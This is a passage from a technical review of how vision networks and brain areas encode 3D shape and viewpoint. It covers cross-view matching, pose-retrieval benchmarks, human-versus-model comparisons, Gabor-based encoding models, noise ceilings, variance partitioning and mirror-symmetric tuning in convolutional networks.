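| CLIP (base), one quarter | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

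All the networks got much worse as the views moved apart. Stable Diffusion was almost as good as DINOv2 for similar views but fell to 11% for the most different ones, only slightly above the 7 to 8% that the worst features in the study scored.

Some of the same networks did well on single photographs. A small nonlinear decoder trained on DINOv2's features estimated depth to within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 95% of pixels in indoor scenes, compared with 52% for CLIP. Features from Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 also gave good estimates of surface orientation. El Banani and colleagues conclude that these networks encode the visible surface but do not represent it consistently across views.

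Stable Diffusion's features matched legs to legs and seat corners to seat corners on chairs seen from very different directions, but often matched the wrong leg or corner. The features seem to combine the type of part with its position in the picture, so a leg on the right matches another leg on the right. *Preserve, Then Resolve* (2026) had to correct a similar positional bias in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, before using it for matching.

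Recall still fell as the viewpoint changed after the correction, but the correct match was often nearby in feature space. When *Preserve, Then Resolve* accepted a match among the five nearest neighbours instead of only the nearest, recall rose by 32 to 45 percentage points, depending on the range of viewpoints. Accepting more neighbours also lets in more wrong matches, but the gain in recall means that a failed nearest-neighbour match is weak evidence that the features lack the information.

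Newer networks do better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an overall recall of 64.4% on NAVI, about 4 points above DINOv2. Training on several views of the same scene helps most where ordinary features fail. *DINOcular* (2026) found the clearest benefit at large viewpoint changes. In *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025), matching errors stayed low for the paper's features as the views moved apart, but rose steadily for all the baselines.

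Matching across small rotations is weak evidence of high-level representation, because a patch of surface hardly changes between similar views. Features from only a quarter of the way through DeiT III, an image classifier, had a recall of 89% below 30 degrees, but 12% above 90 degrees. Matches across large rotations are harder to explain by the local pattern of edges, although a distinctive colour would survive any rotation. Probe3D compared only pretrained networks, so we can't tell how well colours and edges alone would match views. A baseline using such low-level features is practical, since *CAMEO* (2025) included dense SIFT, which describes each patch by histograms of its edge directions, in its own NAVI comparison.

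### Good matching with poor reconstruction

Comparing different types of network, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* that the networks that match points best between frames are not the best starting point for reconstructing a scene. This suggests that matching accuracy is not a reliable way to compare the 3D information in their features. To test reconstruction, they trained a shallow transformer to predict each pixel's depth, its 3D position relative to the first frame, and the camera's pose from frozen features of four video frames. To test matching, they found the point in another frame with the most similar features and measured its distance in pixels from the true position.

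These are the reconstruction errors for videos of single objects (lower is better):

| Features | 3D position | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.559 | 0.209 |
| CogVideoX (video generator) | 0.485 | 0.231 |
| V-JEPA (self-supervised video encoder) | 0.439 | 0.214 |
| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 0.284 | 0.151 |
| Fast3R (trained for 3D reconstruction) | 0.262 | 0.145 |

DINOv2 matched points especially well, better than V-JEPA, but had the largest error in 3D position. V-JEPA also matched well, and its reconstruction was better than CogVideoX's but far worse than WAN2.1-14B's. Among the video generators, those that matched better also reconstructed better. Matching may therefore be a reasonable way to rank networks of one type, but it is a poor proxy for 3D information when comparing networks of different types.

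Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why matching could be worse without any loss of geometric information. Features from a diffusion model depend on the noise that the experimenter adds, so the same point on an object can have different features in two frames even if its position is easy to decode. Video networks may also encode local motion, which differs between frames.

DINOv2's poor 3D positions may be due more to its input than to what it learned. It processed each frame in isolation, so the probe had to work out how the frames fit together, while the video networks had already combined them. DINOv2's depth error, which depends less on relating the frames, was slightly lower than V-JEPA's. Huang and colleagues included DINOv2 as a control because a probe might estimate geometry from the video itself, but a probe on raw pixels would have tested this possibility more directly.

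*Multiview Equivariance Improves 3D Correspondence Understanding with Minimal Feature Finetuning* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that networks with more consistent features across views were also better at estimating object pose, tracking points in video and matching parts between different objects of the same category. But its methods for all three tasks work by matching features, so some correlation is to be expected.

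### Retrieving the nearest pose

*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) is the largest test of pose retrieval. It compares 31 checkpoints (saved versions of trained networks) from 10 families, using 125 objects that range from toys and household goods to industrial parts. Each object has 162 *templates*, which are pictures rendered at known rotations. The query is either one of these templates, held out from the rest, or one of about 20,000 crops from real photographs. The task is to use the network's features to rank the object's templates by how close their pose is to the query's.

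To compare the query with a template, Yeasmin and colleagues discard the background patches and find the most similar template patch for each query patch, wherever it is in the picture. They drop matches with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and average the rest. (This is how the text describes it, though the printed formula takes the maximum.)

The correct ranking comes from the rotation distance. If R_a and R_b are the rotation matrices of two views, the angle between them is

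d = arccos((tr(R_aᵀR_b) − 1)/2)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The relevance of a template is 1 − d/180°, so it is 1 for the same rotation, 0.5 for a rotation 90 degrees away and 0 for the opposite extreme. Some objects look identical after certain rotations. For a plain square table, a quarter turn changes nothing, so Yeasmin and colleagues take the smallest d over all the equivalent rotations. For a bottle, they ignore rotation around its axis.

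The main score, nDCG@5, uses the five templates that the network ranks highest:

DCG = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 5

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the template in place i, and a good template counts for more in first place than in fifth. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives a score with a maximum of 1. If all five templates were 90 degrees off and the best available ones had a relevance of 0.9, the score would still be 0.56. Yeasmin and colleagues give no score for a random ranking, but by a rough calculation it would be 0.4 to 0.5 for an object without symmetries.

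On this scale, the networks did well with rendered queries and much less well with photographs. The average scores were 0.91 and 0.63. With photographs, 44% of the top five templates were more than 90 degrees off, compared with 8% for renderings. Some families held up better than others (these scores are for the last layer and include the smoothing step described below):

| nDCG@5 | Renderings | Photographs |
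|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.736 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.925 | 0.713 |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| DINO | 0.918 | 0.626 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.841 | 0.571 |
| DeiT III | 0.879 | 0.524 |

Symmetric objects make the drop from renderings to photographs look smaller than it is, because more answers count as correct for them. The relative drop was 11% for the most symmetric objects and 31% for those with no symmetry.

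The best layer also depended on the query. Yeasmin and colleagues tried four depths. For renderings, the layer about 45% of the way through the network was best in 22 of the 31 checkpoints, and the last layer was almost never best. For photographs, 18 checkpoints did best at about 70% or at the last layer. They interpret this as a trade-off between pose information, which is sharpest in the middle layers, and robustness to changes in appearance, which is greater in later ones. This is plausible, and *FoundPose* (2023) had already found that an intermediate DINOv2 layer, number 18 of 23, gave the most accurate poses.

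Larger networks were not reliably better. DINOv3-Small, with 21 million parameters, scored 0.777 on photographs, the highest among the small, base and large networks. DINOv2-Giant, with 1.1 billion, scored 0.771, so fifty times as many parameters brought no measurable benefit here. The difference is too small to show that the smaller network is better, and the top few DINOv2 and DINOv3 checkpoints were not statistically distinguishable. The networks also differ in training data and method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

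Yeasmin and colleagues then smoothed the scores. Each template's new score is 80% its original score and 20% a weighted average of the scores of the templates closest to it in pose. This raised nDCG@5 from 0.912 to 0.927 for renderings and from 0.631 to 0.641 for photographs. Among the top five templates for renderings, the share more than 90 degrees off fell by 18%. Smoothing helped in 97% of the network-object combinations for renderings and in 73% for photographs. It made results worse in 25% of those for photographs, and in 41% when other things hid most of the object.

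They take the gains as evidence that the features retain the structure of pose space, and that the errors are compatible with this structure and are not random noise. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because averaging over neighbours is a standard way to remove random noise from any quantity that varies smoothly. It helps most when the errors of neighbouring templates are unrelated, and least when a group of neighbouring templates all score too high, as might happen if a network confused the front of an object with its back. The gains do suggest that the underlying similarity varies smoothly with pose, but the smoothing uses the true poses of the templates, which the features did not supply.

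### What an edge histogram would achieve

Almost any image descriptor should vary smoothly with pose. When an object turns by a few degrees, its outline and edges shift a little, so a blurred copy of the image, a histogram of its edge directions and the shape of its silhouette all change only slightly. The nearest neighbours found with any of these descriptors will tend to show nearby poses, even though none of the descriptors represents a rotation. (The adapters that Chen and colleagues fitted for camera motion relied on much the same smoothness.) nDCG@5 scores only the top five of the 162 templates, so it mostly tests this local similarity.

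Smoothness does not guarantee that very different poses look different. From far enough away, an object's silhouettes from opposite directions are mirror images, so a silhouette descriptor would probably confuse the front and back of a nearly symmetric object. The networks rarely made errors of more than 90 degrees on renderings, which may mean they use more than silhouettes, but interior edges could be enough to distinguish front from back.

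PoseBench has no baseline that uses pixels, edges or an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 0.91 on renderings comes from learning. Older work suggests that hand-made descriptors would do fairly well. *Learning Descriptors for Object Recognition and 3D Pose Estimation* (2015) compared learned descriptors with two hand-made ones, HOG (histograms of edge directions) and LineMOD. With images from a depth camera, the nearest neighbour was within 20 degrees of the correct pose for 59% of queries with LineMOD and 95% with the learned descriptor. The search also covered 15 objects, and LineMOD retrieved the right one only 70% of the time. PoseBench searches only the templates of the correct object, which removes that source of error.

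The most useful addition would be an edge-histogram baseline and an untrained copy of each network, scored with the same procedure. If edge histograms also reached about 0.9 on renderings, high scores there would be no evidence of a learned representation of pose. If edge histograms fell to the level of a random ranking on photographs while DINOv2 stayed at 0.74, this would show that DINOv2's features follow something that, unlike raw edges, survives changes in lighting, background and surface appearance. That could still be the object's outline, found more reliably. An experimenter could test this by checking whether the features distinguish views with similar outlines but very different poses.

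### People and networks on the same objects

Psychologists have long used changes of viewpoint to prevent people from solving shape tasks by comparing simple image features. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, built a benchmark called MOCHI on this idea. Each trial shows two pictures of one object from different viewpoints and one picture of another object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. The benchmark has over 2,000 such triplets, which show objects including chairs, cars, faces and invented abstract shapes. More than 500 people took part.

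Bonnen and colleagues computed each network's features for each picture separately. They then trained a linear classifier to judge, from the difference between two pictures' feature vectors, whether the pictures showed the same object. The training data came from other, similar triplets. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 78, the largest DINOv2 44, the best CLIP model 33 and masked autoencoders about 0.

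This last result is striking because masked autoencoders came close to DINOv2 in PoseBench. One explanation is that training them to reconstruct missing pixels produces features that stay close to the picture's appearance. Such features would be good for finding a similar pose of the same object but bad for recognising the object from another side. The comparison is loose, since MOCHI used the CLS token of these networks and PoseBench used their patches, but it suggests that a high pose-retrieval score may not be evidence of general 3D understanding.

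Changing the viewpoint doesn't remove every shortcut. MOCHI includes trials with very dissimilar objects, which people can probably solve by colour or texture, and DINOv2 approached human accuracy on these. On some trials with similar objects, DINOv2 was at chance while people still did well. People also had time to look around each picture. In earlier experiments that Bonnen and colleagues cite, people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second were about as accurate as the networks.

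A network has since matched human performance. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, which learns to predict depth and camera positions from several views of a scene. Without any training on the task, they gave it the three pictures in pairs and read out its confidence in its depth estimates. Two views of the same object should fit together and give high confidence, so the odd one out is the picture whose pairs have the lowest confidence. VGGT scored 83 and people scored 79, a difference that was not statistically significant.

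DINOv2-Large scored only 29 in the same study, using the cosine similarity between separately computed features. But VGGT uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage, which suggests that DINOv2's features contain much of the necessary information and that a simple distance between two feature vectors does not capture it. Training on several views was not enough by itself, since three other multi-view networks (DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3) did not reach human accuracy. Because VGGT learned from depth and camera positions, its success is weak evidence of what a network learns from single pictures without such labels.

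VGGT also tended to do poorly on the trials that were hard for people. Across 30 groups of trials, its confidence correlated with human accuracy at 0.83. People were slower on trials where the correct answer emerged in a later layer of the network, but the correlation was only 0.16 after controlling for confidence. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the same trials may be hard for people and the network even if they don't solve them in the same way.

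General-purpose vision language models are still worse than people at relating different views. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people beat the best models by 16 to 27 percentage points on two such tasks, one about projections of a 3D structure and one about reconstructing it. The human scores are rough because they come from about 30 responses per task. On a simpler yes-or-no question, whether one column of the structure exceeded a given threshold, the best open model beat people by 27 points.

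## Predicting responses from the image with encoding models

An *encoding model* predicts the response from the stimulus, the reverse of what a probe does. Ding's test for a shared plane was a simple example, but someone had to supply the viewing angle. An *image-computable* encoding model needs only the pixels, so it can test fairly directly whether low-level image statistics are enough to produce a response that looks like a code for viewpoint.

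### From pixels to a predicted response

Most low-level encoding models start with a bank of oriented filters, often Gabor filters. With its centre at (0, 0), a Gabor filter has the values

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) · cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)

Here s sets the size of the patch, f is the number of stripes per pixel (the spatial frequency), θ is the direction in which light and dark alternate, and φ is the phase, which slides the stripes within the patch. A typical model works as follows:

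1. At every position p, multiply the image by each filter and add up the products. For each orientation and scale, do this with two filters whose phases differ by 90 degrees, to get a₁(p) and a₂(p).
2. Combine the two results into the energy, e(p) = √(a₁(p)² + a₂(p)²).
3. Pool over space: Eₖ = Σₚ g(p) eₖ(p), where k stands for one combination of orientation and scale. The weights g(p), usually a Gaussian, are largest at the centre of the region that drives the response.
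4. Predict the response as ŷ = c + Σₖ wₖEₖ.
5. Fit the weights to the measured responses y by ridge regression, as for a probe, and calculate R² on other images.

Without step 2, the prediction would be a weighted sum of pixels. If a striped pattern slides across a pair of filters, a₁ and a₂ rise and fall like a cosine and a sine, so the energy stays the same. Energy therefore measures how much structure of a given orientation and size is present, regardless of its exact position or which side of an edge is brighter.

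As with brightness, the pooling region affects which viewpoint code the model can imitate. Mirroring a picture leaves horizontal stripes horizontal, so a unit that follows horizontal energy over the whole picture will appear mirror-symmetric, while one that follows it in the left half may appear view-tuned. (Revsine and colleagues' simulated two-hemisphere network for face views exploits this difference.)

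### Identifying photographs from brain scans

In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) showed how much a model of this kind can predict. They scanned two people viewing 1,750 photographs and fitted a separate model to each voxel in the first three visual areas, V1 to V3. The final models used eight orientations and five scales, with a single filter position at the coarsest scale and a 16 by 16 grid at the finest. This gives 2,728 energy values, plus one value for overall luminance.

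Each value had its own weight, so there were more weights than photographs. To prevent overfitting, they started with all the weights at zero, adjusted them in small steps and stopped when the error on a reserved fifth of the responses no longer fell. Like the ridge penalty, early stopping keeps the weights small. A model without the energy step fitted very poorly.

They then recorded responses to 120 new photographs. They predicted the activity of 500 voxels for each photograph and matched each recording to the photograph whose prediction correlated best with it. The match was correct for 92% of the photographs in one person and 72% in the other, compared with 0.8% by guessing.

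A model that included only the location and size of the part of the visual field each voxel responds to did much worse than the full model. By extrapolation, its accuracy would drop to 10% with about 126,000 candidate photographs, compared with about 3 billion for the full model. These figures are rough, since the largest set Kay and colleagues tested had 1,000 photographs, but the difference is large enough to show that orientation and scale mattered as well as the location of light and dark.

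The model has no features for objects, faces or cameras. If it can identify one photograph out of 120 from brain activity, it could probably also distinguish a left profile from a right one. Decoding viewpoint from these areas would therefore be weak evidence that they represent anything beyond oriented energy. However, the model was less adequate further along the visual pathway. Among voxels with a clear signal, its predictions were significant for 93 to 94% in V1 but only 61 to 62% in V3.

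### Noise ceilings

Brain responses vary from one presentation to the next, so even a perfect model can't predict them exactly. The *noise ceiling*, γ, is the share of the variance in the measured responses that a perfect model could explain. Suppose that the true responses have variance S across images, that each presentation adds independent noise with variance N, and that the experimenter averages m presentations. Then

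γ = S / (S + N/m)

If the noise variance is four times S and there are 12 presentations, γ is 0.75. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the measurements explains 36% of the variance, which is 0.36/0.75 = 48% of what it could have explained. Dividing the correlation by √γ gives a corrected correlation of 0.69.

The correction becomes unreliable when the signal is weak. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, give the example of a voxel with a ceiling of 0.0001 and a correlation of 0.07. Dividing by √γ would give a "correlation" of 7. To avoid this, they discarded voxels with a ceiling below 0.04. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, reported uncorrected correlations in their encoding analysis, arguing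 that the correction can mix up data quality with effect size.

### From voxels to network units

The same procedure works for a network if y is the activation of one unit. A frozen network normally gives the same response to an image every time, so the noise ceiling is 1, and any unexplained variance is a failure of the encoding model. With a diffusion model, the experimenter has to hold the added noise fixed or average over it. A renderer can also produce thousands of views of each head, while a scanner session allows a few hundred pictures.

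In a convolutional network, the experimenter must choose whether to predict the activation at one position in a feature map or the average over the map. As with probes, all views of one head should be in the same set, either training or test.

One can calculate a single R² for a whole layer from the errors summed over all units, as Ding did for the shared plane. But a property can be important and still explain little of the variance, as in Lampinen and colleagues' small network, and this score can hide it. A low-level model could reach an R² of 0.9 for a layer and miss a viewpoint code in the remaining tenth of the variance. It is safer to report the score for each unit, or to train a viewpoint probe and test how well the low-level model predicts the probe's output.

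### A ladder of rival models

An encoding model's score is hard to interpret without the scores of rivals fitted to the same responses. For viewpoint, the obvious rivals are:

| Features | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Brightness at each position |
| Oriented energy | The amount of structure at each orientation and scale |
| Texture statistics | How energy at different positions, orientations and scales varies together |
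| Labels | Viewpoint, identity or category, supplied by a person or a renderer |
| Features of a trained network | Whatever that network learned to compute |

Viewpoint researchers already use oriented energy as a control. *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex* ran the same images through a V1 model with 96 units based on Gabor filters, to check whether the similarities in the monkey recordings could arise in V1.

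Texture statistics are a more demanding control. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023), in *A Texture Statistics Encoding Model Reveals Hierarchical Feature Selectivity*, calculated 641 of them, using a texture model that Portilla and Simoncelli proposed in 2000. It starts with a steerable pyramid, a bank of filters that covers all orientations and scales evenly. Of the 641 statistics, 49 are simple summaries, such as the variance of the pixels or the mean energy at one orientation and scale. The other 592 are correlations:

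- Correlating an energy map with a shifted copy of itself picks up repeating patterns.
- Correlating the maps for two orientations picks up crosses and curved lines.
- Correlating the maps for two scales helps distinguish the edge of an object from a thin line or a gradual change in shading.

Henderson and colleagues fitted this model to brain scans of eight people, most of whom had seen nearly 10,000 photographs. For each voxel, they tried 1,456 Gaussian pooling regions and kept the one with the smallest error on held-out training images. They used separate ridge penalties for the summaries and the correlations, so that the two groups' weights could shrink by different amounts. They used about 1,000 photographs for the final test.

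The model predicted responses throughout the visual cortex, including areas selective for faces, bodies and places, though it was most accurate in early and middle areas. The correlations contributed more in higher areas than in early ones. If deeper network layers behave similarly, a baseline that includes nothing beyond oriented energy will underestimate how much of their activity generic image properties can explain.

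Experimenters can also use texture statistics to make new images. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, took 5,640 photographs of textures and synthesised a grey version of each that matched its Portilla–Simoncelli statistics. They then tested whether images that were close neighbours in one network were also close in another. On the synthetic textures, agreement was strong among CLIP, DINOv2 and the image generator iGPT, but only weak between these and the convolutional network VGG-19. On photographs of objects, agreement was fairly good among all four, so networks can respond similarly to objects but differently to texture statistics. The comparison doesn't measure how much of a unit's response these statistics explain. To measure that, one could synthesise textures from pictures of heads and compare the unit's responses to the textures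 and the originals.

Unlike image features, labels contain nothing about the picture except the property they name. The most flexible viewpoint model has one column for each view and predicts the average response to that view. No other model based only on viewpoint can fit the training responses better, so its score is an approximate upper limit for any viewpoint code. In a mirror-symmetric model, each view shares a column with its mirror view. If merging the columns hardly lowers the score, the tuning is close to mirror-symmetric. Neither model can explain why responses differ between people seen from the same direction. A low-level model often can, so it may score higher for reasons unrelated to viewpoint.

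Features of a trained network usually predict responses well, but this is weak evidence of what kind of representation they match. Bavaresco and colleagues gave captions of 906 photographs to language models trained only on text, then used the resulting vectors to predict brain responses to the photographs. In areas selective for faces, bodies and places, the best captions predicted responses almost as well as features from vision networks did. The captions presumably succeed because a photograph's content correlates with both its description and its appearance.

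### Dividing the explained variance

*Variance partitioning* measures how far two models explain the same part of a response. The experimenter fits each model alone, then fits a third model with both sets of features. Suppose that low-level features give an R² of 0.40 for a unit, viewpoint labels give 0.35, and both together give 0.45. Then:

- unique to the low-level features: 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10
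- unique to viewpoint: 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05
- shared: 0.40 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.30

Most of what either model explains is shared with the other. The shared part measures how well either model can substitute for the other on these images, which depends heavily on how the images were made. It would be wrong to credit it to the low-level features because they are simpler, to credit it to viewpoint because it is more interesting, or to split it equally.

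To see why, take two imaginary units. One exactly follows the brightness of the left half of the picture and the other exactly follows head angle. Suppose that head angle explains 66% of the variance in left-half brightness, which was the average for the measures that Revsine and colleagues tested. The R² values are:

| | Brightness model | Head-angle model | Both | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
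| Unit that follows brightness | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Unit that follows head angle | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The shared part is the same across the units, although they have nothing in common except the images. Only the unique parts, each 0.34, distinguish the units, and these parts shrink as brightness and head angle become more correlated.

Real units are harder to interpret because no model captures the whole response. The 0.05 unique to viewpoint in the first example might come from a viewpoint code, from a cue that the low-level model left out, or from a cue that affects the unit nonlinearly. The 0.10 unique to the low-level features might come from differences between people shown in the same view.

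More pictures of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would not reduce the shared variance. Separating the contributions of viewpoint and the low-level features requires pictures in which the two vary independently, for example heads rendered in every view with the lamp on the left, on the right and in front. If the two sets of features are uncorrelated, their R² values add up to that of the combined model, and all the variance each set explains is unique to it. This independence is much easier to arrange for a network than for a person in a scanner.

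On held-out images, a combined model can overfit and predict worse than one of its component models, which makes another component's unique contribution negative. Ridge regression also complicates the comparison, because the penalty may shrink a feature more in one model than in another. Lescroart and colleagues therefore used ordinary least squares, which was possible because their largest model had only 33 features.

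### Three explanations of the same brain areas

Three areas of the human brain respond more to scenes than to objects: the parahippocampal place area, the retrosplenial complex and the occipital place area. Researchers had variously proposed that they represent simple image frequencies, the distance to things, or the kinds of things present. Lescroart and colleagues compared these proposals on scans of four people who had viewed 1,386 photographs, using 1,260 for fitting and 126 for testing. They built three sets of features:

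- *Fourier power*: nine numbers, one for the total and eight for the relative power at four orientations and two ranges of spatial frequency.
- *Distance*: five categories, from under 2 feet to over 100 feet, based on the median of three people's ratings.
- *Object category*: 19 labels that people had assigned, such as "sky", "furniture" and "land mammal".

All three models predicted responses in all three areas. The category model was the most accurate in the parahippocampal and occipital areas, and about as accurate as the distance model in the retrosplenial complex. Most of the variance that any model explained was explained by all three, and only the category model explained some that the others did not. Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for preferring one of the three hypotheses. That seems slightly too cautious, because the variance explained only by the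 category model counts in favour of the category hypothesis, though that model's advantage in accuracy varied from person to person.

Each model's fitted weights looked convincing on their own. The scene areas appeared to prefer distant scenes, buildings and, less consistently, horizontal and vertical edges. But by the same standard, V1 appeared to prefer fruit and vegetables, which it almost certainly doesn't represent. Variance partitioning gave the expected result in V1, where only Fourier power explained any unique variance.

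The correlations between features of different models had an average magnitude of 0.11, but the features that drove the scene areas were among the more strongly correlated ones. "Sky", for example, had a correlation of 0.39 with the second-furthest distance category and 0.27 with fine horizontal structure. Lescroart and colleagues simulated 761 voxels with the same features but nearly random weights, and each model then explained some unique variance. When they used the weights estimated from the real voxels, the variance was again mostly shared.

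A low average correlation between viewpoint and a set of image measures therefore does little to rule out a low-level explanation, because viewpoint may still correlate with the particular measures that drive the unit.

Equalising one image property may not help either. An earlier experiment matched the total high-frequency power of large and small scenes, but Lescroart and colleagues point out that this probably left differences at particular orientations. They recommend choosing natural images that vary widely but have weaker correlations between rival features. Filtering out a suspect frequency is less reliable, because nonlinear processing in the visual system can reintroduce it.

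### Surfaces or edges

The next attempt gave a clearer answer, but a later experiment contradicted it. Gallant Lab's *Human scene-selective areas represent 3D configurations of surfaces* (2019) used computer-rendered videos to test a model based on the distance and orientation of large surfaces such as walls and floors. In all three scene areas, the surface model decisively outperformed a Gabor model, which did more than twice as well as a coarser measure of orientation and spatial frequency. Distance and openness mattered most.

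The weak point was the baseline, which used still frames although the people had watched moving scenes. When a camera moves, nearby surfaces sweep across the picture faster than distant ones, so simple motion signals carry information about distance. The surface model might have received credit for responses to motion that the baseline could not predict. (Ding's outline-and-shadow baseline had a similar gap, because it left out the floor.)

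Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences (2026), in *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*, avoided the problem by using 300 still photographs of real places. They chose the photographs to distinguish two versions of the surface model, one summarising the whole picture and the other summarising each quarter separately. In the chosen photographs, the Gabor features also happened to correlate only weakly with both surface models.

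In a reversal of the earlier result, the Gabor model predicted responses better than both surface models in every scene area, though all the models did better than chance. The Gabor model was also the only one for which variance partitioning found a unique contribution.

This seriously challenges the 2019 result, but it doesn't show that the missing motion signals were responsible for that result. Both the images and the baseline changed, and surfaces may drive these areas more strongly when motion makes them easy to see. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues also note that the areas may encode surfaces through combinations of orientation and spatial frequency. If so, a Gabor model would capture some of the information about surfaces.

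### Orientation preferences from the edge of a picture

An image-computable model can also reveal an effect of the stimulus that researchers hadn't considered as an alternative explanation. In many brain-scan experiments, people view gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) through a ring-shaped window, and voxels in V1 tend to respond most to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze. Researchers had taken this radial bias as evidence about neurons' orientation preferences.

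Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, ran the same gratings through a steerable pyramid and added up the energy over all orientations. The sum showed the same radial bias as the voxels, even though it should not favour any orientation, since the filters cover them evenly.

The bias comes from the window. Cutting off a grating at an edge spreads its energy to neighbouring orientations and spatial frequencies. If the stripes meet the edge at a right angle, the energy spreads mainly to other orientations, which the sum still includes. If the stripes run parallel to the edge, it spreads mainly to other spatial frequencies, so less remains at the original scale. Radial stripes meet a ring's edge at a right angle.

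If this explanation is right, the preference should be radial when the contrast of the grating varies in concentric rings, and should turn by 90 degrees when it varies in wedges. Roth and colleagues scanned 13 people and found this shift in V1. A decoder trained to read orientation from responses to one kind of pattern scored below chance on the other kind, but well above chance after they shifted the labels by 90 degrees. Gradual changes in contrast had the same effect as sharp ones, so blurring the edge of a stimulus doesn't remove the problem.

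The shift is strong evidence because the model predicted it for new stimuli. The predictions for individual voxels were much less accurate, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.20 between predicted and measured preferences, though several sources of measurement noise would lower these figures. The result also does not rule out genuine orientation preferences at this scale, which *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* later reported from responses to natural scenes.

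Pictures used to study viewpoint have similar edges. The outline of a head on a plain background, or a mask that hides the hair and neck, acts as a window whose shape changes as the head turns. A network unit that sums energy over all orientations could therefore appear to prefer certain views because of how the face's texture meets the edge of this window. One could test this by keeping the heads and changing the mask or background. If the preferred view also changes, the unit's apparent viewpoint tuning depends at least partly on the edge.

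## Mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional networks

Whole-image brightness can produce what looks like mirror-symmetric tuning, so finding this tuning in one network is weak evidence that it represents viewpoint. A better test is to vary what a network learns while keeping the test pictures the same. Farzmahdi and colleagues did this with small convolutional networks and explained how the tuning could arise from learned features. Their evidence comes from older networks, mostly AlexNet (2012), and the newest one they tested was ConvNeXt (2022).

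### Measuring mirror symmetry

The test pictures show 225 computer-generated objects, 25 each of faces, cars, boats, chairs, airplanes, animals, tools, fruits and flowers. Each object appears in nine views, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right in steps of 22.5 degrees. All 2,025 pictures are greyscale with a uniform grey background, and the objects' pixels have the same mean luminance and contrast in every picture.

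Farzmahdi and colleagues used correlation distances to calculate a 9 by 9 representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) for each object and layer. They first standardised each unit's activations over the whole image set, which includes recentering them. AlexNet's layers showed a similar pattern without this step.

Their index of mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning compares each RDM with a copy whose columns are in reverse order. If the n views are numbered from left to right, the mirror view of view k is view n + 1 − k, so the reversed copy is

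Dᴴ(j, k) = D(j, n + 1 − k)

The index is the Pearson correlation between the entries of D and Dᴴ, averaged over the objects in a category. If a layer responds identically to mirror views, swapping a view for its mirror view does not change any distances, so the index is 1.

For example, take four views at 67.5 and 22.5 degrees to the left and right. The table gives the rows of two RDMs, one for a perfectly mirror-symmetric layer and one for a view-tuned layer in which distance is proportional to the angle between views:

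| View | Mirror-symmetric | Reversed | View-tuned | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 67.5° | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 0 |
| Left 22.5° | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 2 | 2 1 0 1 |
| Right 22.5° | 1 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 2 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 2 |
| Right 67.5° | 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 3 2 1 0 | 0 1 2 3 |

The mirror-symmetric RDM is unchanged when reversed, so its index is 1. The 16 entries of the view-tuned RDM have a mean of 1.25. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 15, and the products of each deviation and its counterpart in the reversed RDM add up to −9, so the index is −9/15 = −0.6.

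Farzmahdi and colleagues leave out the front view because it is its own mirror view. Its column stays in place when the order of views is reversed, which raises the correlation for any layer. With five views 45 degrees apart, the view-tuned pattern would score −0.56 with the front view and −0.81 without it.

Unlike a model RDM, the index requires no assumption about how far apart non-mirror views should be. But it ignores scale because it is a correlation, so a layer that hardly responds to viewpoint could still score close to 1 if its tiny differences were symmetric. Farzmahdi and colleagues expect a view-invariant layer to score near zero because the small remaining distances would be noise, but a frozen network normally has no noise.

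### The jump at the first fully connected layer

AlexNet's scores fell into three groups:

| Objects | Convolutional layers | First fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, chairs, airplanes, tools, animals | Below 0.1, sometimes negative | Above 0.6 |
| Cars, boats | High from the first layer | High |
| Fruits, flowers | Low | Low |

To explain the differences, Farzmahdi and colleagues measured how closely the left half of each picture matched a flipped copy of the right half. Cars and boats look fairly symmetric from the side as well as from the front, so a simple comparison of pixels would treat a car facing left as similar to one facing right. Cars and boats also scored high in the early layers of an untrained AlexNet, so the researchers suggest that low-level features may be responsible. A high index alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything about viewpoint.

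Faces are a better test than fruits and flowers because a profile looks very different from its mirror image. Fruits and flowers look much the same from every side, so there is little viewpoint tuning to measure.

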